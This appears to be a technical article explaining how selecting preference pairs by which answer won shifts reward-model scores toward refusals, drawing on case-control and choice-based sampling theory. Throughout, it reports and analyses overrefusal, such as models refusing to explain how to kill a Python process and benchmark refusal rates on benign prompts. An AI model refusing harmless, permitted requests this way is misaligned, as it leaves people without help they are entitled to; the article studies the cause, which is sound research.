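# How outcome-dependent selection of feedback data distorts learned reward models

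## Preference data, reward models and three ways of selecting examples

To build a chat assistant, developers first train a language model to predict text in a very large corpus, then fine-tune it on written examples of good answers. Next, they use judgements about which of two answers is better to fit a reward model, a second model that scores each answer, and they adjust the assistant until its answers score highly. This training is partly meant to make the assistant safe, so that it refuses requests such as one for help with a poisoning, but sometimes it makes the assistant refuse harmless requests as well.

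A familiar example of a harmless request that a model refuses is "How can I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a running program. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, answered with an apology and a statement that it cannot assist with illegal or harmful activities (*Think Before Refusal*, 2025). The choice of training examples could have caused this refusal.

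Some evidence suggests this. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), Olmo-3-7B, a base model (one that has had no fine-tuning), answered the question in all eight tries, although adding a few cue words can make even this model refuse. When the fine-tuning examples for Llama-2-7B included a short reflection on what the request meant, the model explained how to stop the process. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) edited only the form of the refusals in the training data, and this changed how often four models refused harmless prompts. In these experiments the models imitated written answers, without a reward model, and the researchers changed the content of the safety examples. The results don't show what happens when a developer changes which examples are included.

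Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), whose test suite *XSTest* includes the Python question, did suspect the mix of examples. They suggested that words like "killing" had appeared mostly in unsafe contexts in the data Meta used to fine-tune Llama 2 for safety. They could not check, because Meta had published no details of that data.

Refusals of safe requests may also have causes other than the reward model. The system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places ahead of the user's message, can be one. The largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the 250 safe prompts in the suite with its original system prompt and 14% without it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reproduces a similar refusal by Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and warns against blaming the training method alone, since system prompts and the developer's guidelines for curating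 data also contribute. Separate filters can also block a request, and such a block is not evidence about any reward model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, reports that the classifiers around that model still block some benign cybersecurity work.

### Refusal and overrefusal

A refusal is a reply that declines to do what the prompt asks. Röttger and colleagues count a refusal as full if it leaves the original question unanswered, even if it offers an alternative. Compliance is any direct attempt to answer, accurate or not. A partial refusal combines refusal and compliance, for instance by objecting to "killing time" and then listing ways to pass the time at an airport.

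Overrefusal is the refusal of a harmless request. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), it typically affects benign prompts that superficially resemble toxic ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) defines the overrefusal rate as the probability that a model refuses a benign prompt. It reports rates from 0.26% to 40.70% for 21 open-weight models on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look risky. Across the models, overrefusal was almost uncorrelated with compliance with harmful prompts (r = −0.03), and the model with the highest overrefusal rate still complied with 11.70% of the harmful prompts.

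Leading commercial models now score far better on their developers' own tests. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had an overrefusal rate of 0% without a system prompt and 0.34% in its consumer app, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. The test prompts touched on sensitive subjects in seven languages. Refusals like the Python one are now rare in models that score this well, but the spread in rates among open models shows that overrefusal persists.

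### From prompts to a policy

Lambert divides the standard procedure into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

Developers collect prompts from users or paid workers. For each prompt, they draw two or more answers, preferably from a recent version of the model in training. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, explains that models differ in the patterns of their text, and that pairs from a closely related model make training more robust. An annotator then marks the better answer. Some early projects had annotators use an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced the grade to a win or loss before training. The result is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, the preferred ("chosen") answer and the "rejected" answer.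 The label records only which of the two answers was judged better, so both may be wrong or both may be fine.

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top. It takes a prompt and one answer and outputs a single number. Developers commonly train it on the preference pairs for only one pass to avoid overfitting.

The last step trains the policy, the language model that will answer users. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm maximises r − λ·KL, where r is the score, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and λ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs, using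 direct preference optimization.

Before a reward model is trained, selection can occur in choosing prompts, choosing which answers to compare, and deciding whether to keep each finished pair. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. For most models, people outside the company therefore cannot tell how far the training pairs differ from ordinary use.

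### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from wins and losses to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. Nearly all use one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and that, as Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, notes, Zermelo (1929) and Ford (1957) had each proposed independently. For a prompt x and two answers y and y′, it reads

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

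Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula is simpler in log-odds. The log-odds of an event with probability p are the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 80% has log-odds of ln 4, about 1.39. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that y beats y′ equal the score of y minus the score of y′.

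Training looks for scores under which the recorded labels are as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the penalty that training tries to make small, is

loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the reward model assigns a score of 1.9 to a helpful answer with the right command and 0.5 to a refusal. The gap is 1.4, so the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the helpful answer is σ(1.4), or 80%. The loss is 0.22 if the annotator chose the helpful answer and 1.62 if they chose the refusal.

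Now take 100 such pairs, from closely similar prompts, in which the helpful answer won 80 times and the refusal won 20. The average loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the gap is ln(80/20), or about 1.39. A gap of 0 would raise the loss to 0.69, because the model would treat the two answers as equally likely to win. A gap of 3 would raise it to 0.65, because the 20 refusal wins would add too much loss. It follows from the formula that any reward model flexible enough to set the gap freely learns a gap equal to the helpful answer's log-odds of winning in the training pairs, whether or not those pairs resemble the comparisons annotators would make on ordinary traffic.

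The scores have no natural zero. Adding 100 to both answers' scores does not change the gap between them, the predicted probability or the loss. Cattelan notes that, in paired comparisons generally, two judges can give identical preferences even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. An analyst also cannot relate the items of two separate studies unless at least one item appears in both. A similar limit applies to refusals. The reward model learns which refusal is better from a pair of refusals, and which helpful answer is better from a pair of helpful answers. Direct evidence on whether to refuse or help comes from mixed pairs, in which one answer refuses and the other complies. Other pairs can still indirectly affect whether the model favors refusing or helping, because one network computes all the scores.

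### Three kinds of selection

Developers depart from random sampling mainly because the cases that worry them most are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. A random sample of 100,000 messages would contain about 10 of the former and 50 of the latter. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality, while software development made up about 40% of use, so annotators labeling a random sample would spend much of their time on code.

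OpenAI handles the same scarcity in its safety tests by choosing conversations that are likely to draw out bad responses, and it cautions that error rates on these conversations do not represent average traffic. The same caution applies to training pairs that a developer gathers in a similar way. But there are several ways to gather such pairs, and people tend to call all of these methods "adding safety data".

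In **selection on prompts**, the probability of keeping an example depends only on its prompt, not on its label. The usual case is adding a batch of red-team prompts, which testers write to draw harmful answers out of a model. Annotators compare the answers as usual, and every pair is kept regardless of which answer wins. Developers do this so that the training data includes enough dangerous requests.

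**Outcome-dependent selection** keeps an example with a probability that depends on its label. Econometricians call it choice-based sampling, and epidemiologists call it case-control sampling. A team might keep every mixed pair that the refusal won but only one in five of those that the compliant answer won, or it might buy an extra batch of pairs in which the refusal always wins. Teams do this because a refusal is seldom the better answer in everyday use, so the model might not otherwise learn to refuse. Supervised fine-tuning has a similar practice. Kim and Kim mixed 256 safety examples, whose standard answer was a refusal with an explanation, into 1,024 general instructions, so one example in five taught the model to refuse.

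**Selection on failure** collects examples of the current model's mistakes. A flagged failure is an answer that entered the training data because a user, a tester or a classifier marked it as bad. Users flag some of these with the thumbs-down button in many chat products. Developers collect failures because labelling is most useful where the model is known to go wrong. OpenAI worked this way on GPT-4, according to Röttger and colleagues, who report that an early version responded helpfully to unsafe prompts, so later versions had to learn to refuse them.

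The overall share of pairs that refusals win does not reveal which kind of selection produced a dataset. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 mixed pairs (one refusal and one compliant response) from ordinary prompts, of which refusals win 2%. Adding 1,000 mixed pairs from red-team prompts, of which refusals win 90%, raises the overall share to 46%. If the pairs are added without regard to their labels, the chance that the refusal wins on any given prompt stays the same. A developer could also reach 46% using only ordinary prompts, by discarding most of the pairs in which compliance won. That would raise the chance that the refusal wins on ordinary prompts such as the Python question.

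Failures are harder to classify because the type of selection depends largely on what the developer does after the flag. If the developer makes the flagged answer the rejected half of a pair and someone supplies a better one as the chosen half, the label is settled before anyone compares the two answers. If the developer keeps only the prompt, draws two new answers and lets an annotator choose freely, the procedure is close to selection on prompts. The direction of the preference can also vary, since a flag on a harmful answer tends to produce a pair that a refusal wins, and a flag on an overrefusal tends to do the reverse.

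We need to establish which of these kinds of selection changes the scores that a reward model learns, and by how much. We also need to establish whether the change reaches the policy, since the policy's behavior depends on the KL penalty and, once deployed, on its system prompt as well. Even if a reward model greatly overrated refusals on the Python question, the assistant might still explain how to stop the program.

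## How sampling by outcome changes a fitted model

Epidemiologists selected data by outcome decades before reward models existed. In a case-control study, they compare the pasts of people who have a disease (the cases) and people who do not (the controls). For a rare disease, this costs far less than following a large population until enough people fall ill. According to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, two German-language studies applied the method to smoking in 1939 and 1943, and both found that most lung cancer patients smoked cigarettes. *Evaluating intrinsic and non-intrinsic cancer risk factors* recounts that Doll and Hill suspected tarmac or car fumes when they began their own case-control study in 1950, but found that smoking was far more common among the patients than among matched controls. A later study followed more than 30,000 British doctors forward in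 time and confirmed the link.

Doll and Hill decided how many lung cancer patients to include in their sample, so nobody could use it to estimate how common the disease was, but the link they found with smoking was still valid.

Economists met the same problem in transport planning. Manski and Lerman (1977), in *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples*, considered surveys that select people by the choice they made. It is often cheaper to question transit users at the station and drivers at the parking lot than to interview commuters at home. The number of riders in the data then depends on how many interviews the planners hold at the station, not on how many commuters ride.

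A year earlier, *Alternative Sampling Procedures for Calibrating Disaggregate Choice Models* (Lerman and Manski, 1976) had compared choice-based samples with random samples and with stratified samples, which are drawn by dividing the population by some characteristic and sampling each group at its own rate. Existing methods gave consistent estimates, which approach the right value as the sample grows, for random and stratified samples, but choice-based samples needed a new method.

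### The shift in the log-odds

The effect of sampling by outcome follows from Bayes' rule in a few lines. Let Y be 1 for a case and 0 for a control, and let x stand for the explanatory variables, everything the researcher has recorded about a person apart from the outcome. In the population, a person with variables x is a case with probability p(x), and f(x) = ln(p(x)/(1 − p(x))) is the log-odds. The researcher keeps each case with probability s1 and each control with probability s0, whatever their x. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each outcome among the people kept:

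P(Y = 1 | x, kept) = s1 · p(x) / P(kept | x)

P(Y = 0 | x, kept) = s0 · (1 − p(x)) / P(kept | x)

The denominators are equal, so they cancel when we divide the first line by the second:

odds in the sample = (s1/s0) · p(x)/(1 − p(x)).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If g(x) is the log-odds in the sample, then

g(x) = f(x) + b, with b = ln(s1/s0).

Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local Case-Control Sampling*, give this derivation and call b the log-selection bias. It depends only on the ratio of the two sampling rates, so keeping every case and a fifth of the controls gives the same b as keeping a tenth of the cases and a fiftieth of the controls.

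*Authors' Reply*, a letter by Rosendaal and Reitsma (2006) defending a case-control study, gives figures that illustrate the shift. A trait occurs in 20% of a population, and the risk of disease is 2.5% with the trait and 1% without it. Among 10,000 people, that makes 50 cases and 1,950 controls with the trait, and 80 cases and 7,920 controls without it. Suppose a study keeps all the cases and one control in ten, so that b = ln 10, or about 2.30. The sample then has 50 cases and 195 controls with the trait, and 80 cases and 792 controls without it. The apparent risks rise to 20.4% and 9.2%, and their ratio falls from 2.5 to 2.2. The odds of disease in both groups are exactly ten times what they were, so the ratio between them (the odds ratio) is still 2.54. Rosendaal and Reitsma point out that a case-control study cannot estimate the risks directly, and that the odds ratio is the only measure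 of the trait's effect it can give.

Researchers usually fit such data with logistic regression, which assumes that the log-odds are a weighted sum of the explanatory variables:

f(x) = α + β·x.

The intercept α sets the overall level of the log-odds, and each slope in β is the change in log-odds when its variable rises by one unit. If this model is correct in the population, the log-odds in the sample are (α + b) + β·x. Sampling by outcome therefore shifts the intercept by b but doesn't change the slopes. A researcher who knows b can subtract it from the fitted intercept.

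According to King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, epidemiologists usually credit this result to Prentice and Pyke (1979), while econometricians cite Manski and Lerman, who in turn credited an unpublished comment by Daniel McFadden. Statisticians had known it earlier for models in which every explanatory variable is discrete.

The result depends on the logistic form. Imbens (1992), in *An Efficient Method of Moments Estimator for Discrete Choice Models*, ran simulations with 200 observations each, repeated 200 times. One had a true intercept of 1.31 and a true slope of 1.00, and 75% of the population made the first of two choices. Imbens sampled the two choices in equal numbers and fitted an ordinary logistic regression that ignored the sampling. The average intercept fell to 0.21, while the average slope was 1.03. The drop in the intercept matches the formula,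 since going from 75:25 to 50:50 means s1/s0 = 1/3, and ln(1/3) is −1.10.

The simulations also included probit models, which replace the sigmoid with the cumulative normal curve. In these models, sampling by outcome also changed the slope. With a 90:10 population, the slope averaged 2.06 when the fit did not correct for the sampling and 1.82 when it did. According to the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), Kagan proved in 2001 that the logistic curve is the only one for which sampling by outcome leaves the slopes unchanged.

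Sampling by explanatory variables, unlike sampling by outcome, leaves the estimates from a correct model consistent, including the intercept. Suppose the study in the example above had recruited people with the trait at ten times the usual rate, without looking at who was ill. It would include many more people with the trait, but 2.5% of them would still have the disease. For any given x, the study keeps cases and controls at the same rate, so s1/s0 is 1 and b is 0. Imbens shows the same thing with the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under the model. The likelihood splits into one factor for the outcome given x and another for how often each x occurs. Sampling by x changes only the second factor, which does not contain the parameters the researcher is estimating.

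### Why researchers oversample rare outcomes

Researchers usually have good reason to oversample a rare outcome, because more examples of the common outcome often add little information. King and Zeng worked with a dataset of 303,814 observations, one for each pair of countries in each year since the Second World War. The two countries were at war in only 1,042 of them, or 0.34%. Many of the pairs, such as Burkina Faso and St. Lucia, have little to do with each other, so a researcher learns almost nothing about the causes of war from another year of peace between them.

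In logistic regression, an observation with predicted probability p adds to the precision of the estimates in proportion to p(1 − p). This product peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5, about 74 times its value when p = 0.0034. If the model explains anything, observations of war will tend to have higher predicted probabilities than the rest, and therefore lie closer to 0.5. An additional observation of war then reduces the uncertainty more than an additional observation of peace does.

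If a yes/no explanatory variable has no real effect, the variance of its estimated slope is proportional to 1/n1 + 1/n0, where n1 is the number of cases and n0 the number of controls. For a fixed total, this sum is smallest when the two numbers are equal. If no more cases are available, increasing the number of controls per case from one to two cuts the variance by 25%, and increasing it from one to five cuts it by 40%. Adding even more controls can't cut it by more than 50%.

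King and Zeng give much the same advice. Drawing on work by Cosslett and by Imbens, they report that when both outcomes are plentiful and equally easy to collect, equal shares are optimal in a limited number of cases and close to optimal in many. When the rare outcome is scarce, they recommend collecting all of it and seldom more than about two to five times as many observations of the common one. By the calculation above, keeping all 1,042 wars and five peaceful observations for each would use about 2% of the full dataset and make the variance only about 20% higher than with all the data.

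In Imbens's simulations, sampling the two choices equally improved precision most when one choice was rare. With 200 observations from a population split 90:10 between the choices, the standard error of the logistic slope was 0.33 under random sampling and 0.21 under equal sampling. Random sampling would have needed roughly two and a half times as many observations to match that precision.

Sampling equal shares of events and non-events also reduces a small-sample error. Logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events. King and Zeng approximate the error in the intercept for a simple model with its slope fixed at 1. With 1,000 observations, 1% of them events, the estimated intercept is about 0.05 too low. With equal shares, the approximate error is zero.

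Oversampling distorts some summary statistics, even when the model is correct. *Pseudo-R² statistics under complex sampling* (2017) notes that a case-control sample can hold almost all the information in the population, and that this inflates a common measure of model fit. A researcher who compared fit between a balanced sample and a random one could conclude that the model was better when only the sampling had changed.

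### When the model leaves something out

The results so far about the slopes assume that the logistic model is correct. Fithian and Hastie show what can happen when it is not, using a fictitious study of oatmeal and a rare disease. One person in ten has a family history of the disease, and half the population eats oatmeal, independently of family history. Oatmeal protects people with no family history and harms those who have one. The table gives Fithian and Hastie's log-odds and the counts calculated from them for a population of 100,000 and for a sample that keeps every case and an equal number of controls.

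| Family history | Eats oatmeal | True log-odds | Cases | Controls | Controls kept | Cases as a share of the sample group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | −5 | 301 | 44,699 | 791 | 28% |
| No | Yes | −10 | 2 | 44,998 | 796 | 0.3% |
| Yes | No | −4 | 90 | 4,910 | 87 | 51% |
| Yes | Yes | −1 | 1,345 | 3,655 | 65 | 95% |

The researcher fits a model with one coefficient for oatmeal and one for family history. Oatmeal lowers the true log-odds by 5 in the first group and raises them by 3 in the other, so no single coefficient can be right for both. The model omits an interaction, a term that lets the effect of oatmeal depend on family history. It is therefore misspecified, meaning that no parameter values reproduce the true probabilities.

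Fitted to the full population, the model gives oatmeal a coefficient of 1.4, which multiplies the odds of disease by about 4. Fitted to equal numbers of cases and controls, it gives −0.83, which multiplies them by about 0.44. Oatmeal now appears to protect people, though neither the disease nor the population has changed. Subtracting b from the intercept does not help, because the error is in the slope. (The exact b here is about 4.03. Fithian and Hastie print a shift of 3.8, but their coefficients agree with the exact value.)

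The reversal occurs because fitting a logistic regression makes the predicted number of cases equal the actual number, both overall and within each category, such as oatmeal eaters. In the full population, 1,345 of the 1,738 cases are oatmeal eaters with a family history, and only a positive oatmeal coefficient brings the prediction close to that number. That coefficient is wrong for people without a family history, but their risk is below 1% whether or not they eat oatmeal, so the error involves few cases. In the balanced sample, people without a family history make up more than half of the total, and the share who are cases is 28% among those who avoid oatmeal and 0.3% among those who eat it. A positive coefficient would now produce large errors for this group, so the fitted coefficient is negative.

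The same argument in symbols explains why every sampling ratio gives its own answer. In a large random sample, the fitted parameters satisfy

average of [σ(f(x)) − σ(α + β·x)] · (1, x) = 0,

where σ is the sigmoid and the average runs over the population. After sampling by outcome and subtracting b from the intercept, they satisfy

average of [σ(f(x) + b) − σ(α + β·x + b)] · (1, x) = 0,

where the average runs over the sample. If the model is correct, f(x) equals α + β·x for every x, each bracket is zero at the true parameters, and b makes no difference. In a misspecified model some brackets are positive and others negative, and the fit has to make them cancel. The sigmoid is steep near a probability of 50% and almost flat near 0% and 100%. Adding b slides each group to a different part of the curve, and the same error in log-odds then counts for more in one group and for less in another.

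Recalculating the oatmeal coefficient for other designs shows how smoothly it moves:

| Design | Oatmeal coefficient |
|---|---|
| Full population | 1.4 |
| Five controls per case | 0.66 |
| Two controls per case | −0.09 |
| One control per case | −0.83 |

In a study with two controls per case, oatmeal would appear to have almost no effect. The three designs that sample by outcome fall within the range that King and Zeng recommend for efficiency.

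None of the coefficients describes oatmeal's effect on any actual person. The 1.4 is only this model's best fit to this population, and sampling by explanatory variables would change it too. If a study recruited people with a family history until they made up half the sample, the same calculation would give a coefficient of about 2.7. Unlike sampling by outcome, though, this leaves the true risk in each of the four groups unchanged, so a more flexible model could still recover all four risks without knowing the sampling rates. Adding the interaction also corrects the slopes under sampling by outcome. The coefficients are then −5 for oatmeal and +8 for oatmeal combined with family history, whatever the ratio of cases to controls.

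Researchers can seldom be sure that they have included every such term. Fithian and Hastie point out that a model with 1,000 variables has 500,500 possible quadratic terms, and that including them all would still leave out the cubic ones. But their oatmeal example does not show how big the distortion usually is, because they built it with a very large omitted interaction. King and Zeng describe the loss from misspecification as slight when they compare the usual correction of the intercept with weighting, which changes how much each example counts. This is compatible with the oatmeal example, since the size of the error depends on how much the model leaves out and on how far b moves the groups along the curve.

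### Cases and controls that differ in other ways

A correct model can also give wrong slopes if the chance of being selected varies among the cases or among the controls. King and Zeng warn about this with the example of a researcher who takes all the liver cancer patients at the local hospital as cases and a random selection of the US population without liver cancer as controls. The patients have the disease, but they also sought care, found the right specialist and had the right tests. The researcher meant to select on the outcome alone, but has also selected the cases on these other characteristics.

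The derivation of the shift shows where the damage occurs. Fithian and Hastie note that it remains valid when the keeping probabilities depend on x, except that b becomes a function of x:

g(x) = f(x) + b(x).

Suppose seeing a doctor regularly has no effect on liver cancer. The hospital's records include 80% of the cancers among people who see a doctor regularly and 40% among people who do not, while the controls come from both groups at the same rate. Then b(x) is higher by ln 2, or 0.69, for people who see a doctor regularly. A logistic regression fitted to the sample will give regular visits a slope of 0.69, as if they doubled the odds of cancer. If the researcher has not recorded doctor visits, part of the false effect can appear in the coefficients of correlated variables, such as income. Collecting more patients in the same way makes the wrong estimate more precise, and subtracting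 a single constant can correct only the intercept.

King and Zeng suggest two solutions. The researcher could draw the controls from people who took the same liver cancer test and turned out not to have the disease. The comparison would then be valid, but only for health-conscious people with symptoms like those of liver cancer. Alternatively, the researcher could measure the characteristics that differ, such as the tendency to seek care, and include them in the model. Researchers who study war have an easier task because they usually have a complete list of wars and can do the selecting themselves, whereas in the hospital study patients do much of the selecting when they decide whether to see a doctor.

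### An outcome that nobody samples

Even with constant sampling rates and a correct model, the researcher needs to know b to recover the population's risks. *Regression for partially observed variables and nonparametric quantiles of conditional probabilities* (2007) shows that if the sampling rates are unknown, the data determine only the shifted odds. In Rosendaal and Reitsma's figures, the population has risks of 2.5% and 1%, and the study keeps every case and one control in ten. The resulting sample has the same proportions of cases as a random sample from a population with risks of 20.4% and 9.2%. No analysis of the sample alone can distinguish the two populations, although both give the correct odds ratio.

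If the researcher never samples the controls, the odds ratio cannot be estimated either. Then s0 = 0, so s1/s0 has no finite value and b is infinite. Everyone in the sample is a case, so P(Y = 1 | x, kept) is 1 for every x, whether the population risk is 1% or 99%. A logistic regression fitted to such data has no best intercept, because the loss keeps falling as the intercept rises. Once the intercept is high enough, almost any slopes fit equally well.

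The sample still describes the cases. A planner who interviews people only at the station might learn that 30% of riders own a car. To tell whether car owners are less likely to ride, the planner would also need to know how many of the other commuters own cars, which the planner cannot learn from more interviews at the station.

A planner who has data only on riders can estimate how car ownership relates to riding by adding a sample of all commuters, taken without regard to how they travel. Epidemiologists call the equivalent a case-base study, and *A Regression-Based Method for Estimating Risks and Relative Risks in Case-Base Studies* explains that it yields the ratio of two groups' risks directly. If 30% of riders and 60% of all commuters own a car, Bayes' rule gives (0.3/0.6)/(0.7/0.4), so car owners are about 0.29 times as likely to ride as people without a car. To turn this ratio into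 the probability that a car owner rides, the planner would also need to know what share of all commuters ride.

An outcome can also be missing from only part of the data. Suppose a disease study includes cases of every age but no controls over 80. Then b(x) is infinite for people over 80 and finite for everyone else. A model flexible enough to treat the over-80s separately would predict that all of them have the disease. A logistic regression with a single slope for age would give a less extreme prediction, largely by extrapolating from younger people, and the researcher would have no healthy people over 80 in the sample to check it against.

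## What the same sampling does to a reward model trained on pairs

If a logistic regression model is correct, sampling by outcome adds a constant b to the intercept and doesn't change the slopes. A Bradley–Terry reward model has no intercept, because a constant added to both scores cancels. Selecting preference pairs by which answer won still shifts the log-odds by b, and the reward model can fit that shift only by raising some answers' scores relative to others.

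### Where the shift goes

The following result is a derivation from the Bradley–Terry model and the sampling formula, not an experimental finding. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds for the full set of comparisons, with true scores r(x, y). In a mixed pair, the log-odds that the refusal wins are then r(x, refusal) − r(x, compliance). The developer keeps the pair with probability s1 if the refusal won and s0 if the compliant answer won. By the same use of Bayes' rule as in a case-control study, the log-odds among the kept pairs are

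r(x, refusal) − r(x, compliance) + b, with b = ln(s1/s0).

A reward model matches these log-odds exactly if it gives every compliant answer its true score, r(x, y), and every refusal its true score plus a bonus, r(x, y) + b. Refusals get the same bonus on harmless prompts as on harmful ones, because s1 and s0 do not depend on the prompt.

Adding b to the scores of refusals doesn't change the score difference between two answers of the same type. If both refuse, b cancels, since (r(x, y) + b) − (r(x, y′) + b) = r(x, y) − r(x, y′), and if both comply, neither score includes b. If the developer keeps these pairs regardless of their labels, the new scores fit them as well as the old ones did. The reward model still ranks refusals correctly against other refusals, and helpful answers against other helpful answers.

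We could equally say that every compliant answer loses b. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding any function of the prompt to all the scores leaves the likelihood unchanged. Apart from such additions, the shifted scores are the only ones that fit, as long as the comparisons link all the answers to a prompt, directly or through a chain.

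In regression terms, b becomes part of the slope of a variable that indicates whether an answer is a refusal. If we list the refusal first in every mixed pair, the difference in this variable is always 1, so its slope acts as an intercept. The change in this slope is therefore consistent with the rule that sampling by outcome leaves slopes unchanged.

Sampling by an outcome unrelated to the answers' content would not change the learned scores. Suppose annotators see the two answers side by side in random order, and the developer keeps more of the pairs in which the left-hand answer won. Each answer is on the left half the time, so the developer keeps its wins and losses at the same average rate.

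### Keeping one compliance win in eight

Suppose annotators prefer the refusal in 20% of mixed pairs on harmless prompts and in 90% on harmful ones. A team wants more examples of good refusals, so it keeps every pair where annotators preferred the refusal and one in eight of those where they preferred the compliant answer. Then b = ln 8, or 2.08. The table starts with 4,000 mixed pairs on harmless prompts and 4,000 on harmful ones.

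| | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal wins, all kept | 800 | 3,600 |
| Compliance wins before selection | 3,200 | 400 |
| Compliance wins kept | 400 | 50 |
| Refusals' share of wins before selection | 20% | 90% |
| Refusals' share of wins after selection | 67% | 98.6% |
| Log-odds before selection | −1.39 | 2.20 |
| Log-odds after selection | 0.69 | 4.28 |

Both log-odds rise by 2.08. On harmful prompts this makes little difference, because the refusal was already likely to win. On harmless prompts it reverses the preference, because the refusal's score rises from 0.5 to 2.58, above the helpful answer's 1.9. This happens even though every label in the training data is one that an annotator actually gave.

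The reversal affects only those harmless prompts on which annotators had some doubts but usually preferred an answer. With b = ln 8, refusals score higher than helpful answers wherever they originally won more than one comparison in nine. If refusals win only 2% of the time on a plainly harmless request, selection raises their share to 14%, and the helpful answer still scores higher.

The team could get the same percentages without discarding anything by including each refusal win eight times. The best-fitting scores would be the same, although the two methods leave different amounts of data.

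### Why held-out accuracy misses the shift

Developers commonly test a reward model on held-out preference pairs by counting how often it scores the chosen answer higher. If they hold out the pairs after the selection, this test cannot reveal the shift.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain why in general terms. They start from the pairs as they stand in the dataset, without assuming that true scores exist. For a prompt x and two answers y and y′, they define the conditional preference distribution as

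ω(y beats y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)),

where P(x, y, y′) is the probability that a training example has prompt x, chosen answer y and rejected answer y′. They prove that if some set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces ω, minimising the usual loss recovers ω for practically every pair that the dataset compares. On selected data, ω includes the selection. The scores r(x, y) + b reproduce it exactly, so they are what a sufficiently flexible reward model learns from enough data.

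In the example, the selected data contain 4,850 mixed pairs. The shifted reward model favours the refusal every time and is right on 4,400 of them, or 90.7%. A reward model with the true scores would favour the helpful answer on harmless prompts and be right on only 82.5%. On all 8,000 original pairs, however, the shifted model is right 55% of the time and the model with the true scores is right 85% of the time. A developer who compared the two models only on the selected pairs would choose the worse one.

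Checking the predicted probabilities does not reveal the shift either, because refusals win 67% of the held-out pairs in which the shifted model gives them a 67% chance of winning.

Even on a random test set, the problem might barely change overall accuracy. Suppose mixed pairs on harmless prompts make up 2% of the set. The reversal cuts accuracy on those pairs from 80% to 20%, which lowers overall accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. Pairs in which both responses are the same type can't show the shift, because b cancels. To detect it, the developer needs to measure accuracy on mixed pairs that nobody selected by label, separately for harmless and harmful prompts.

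### When the ratio differs between prompts

Few teams apply the same ratio to every prompt. If the keeping probabilities vary with the prompt, b varies too, just as it varied with doctor visits in the liver cancer example. A refusal to prompt x receives a bonus of b(x) = ln(s1(x)/s0(x)).

Suppose the team applies its one-in-eight rule only to prompts that contain words such as "kill" or "bomb", and keeps all the data for other prompts. Refusing the Python question then gains 2.08, while refusing a question about sorting a list gains nothing. The shifted scores again fit the selected data exactly. The selected data determine only the sum of the true preference and b(x), so we can't tell from them how much of the refusal's lead on the Python question comes from the annotators.

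Buying an extra batch of pairs that refusals always win also makes b vary between prompts, even if the team spreads the batch evenly. Suppose the team adds one such pair for every ten ordinary mixed pairs on each kind of prompt. If refusals originally won a share p of the mixed pairs, their odds rise from p/(1 − p) to (p + 0.1)/(1 − p), so b(x) = ln(1 + 0.1/p).

| Refusals' share of wins before | b(x) | Refusals' share of wins after |
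|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.79 | 10.9% |
| 20% | 0.41 | 27.3% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 90.9% |

By this calculation, the bonus is largest where refusals should seldom win. The batch multiplies the few refusal wins on harmless prompts by six but increases the many refusal wins on harmful prompts by only a ninth. If the team confined the batch to harmful prompts, b(x) would be zero on harmless ones, and a reward model that distinguished the two kinds perfectly would learn no bonus on the harmless ones.

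That last condition requires suitable data. For reliable generalisation, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume that every combination of relevant prompt and answer features has some chance of appearing. A dataset in which refusals appear only on harmful prompts violates this assumption. It contains no mixed pairs on harmless prompts, so b(x) is undefined there and the reward model must extrapolate from harmful prompts.

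### Scores that depend on who built the pairs

In many datasets no annotator compares the two answers. A developer might take the chosen answers from one source, such as a carefully prompted model, and the rejected answers from another. Pukdee and colleagues show what the reward model then learns. If the two answers are independent draws for each prompt, with p₊(y | x) the probability of drawing y as the chosen answer and p₋(y | x) the probability of drawing it as the rejected one, the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly, with the score

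r(x, y) = ln(p₊(y | x)/p₋(y | x)).

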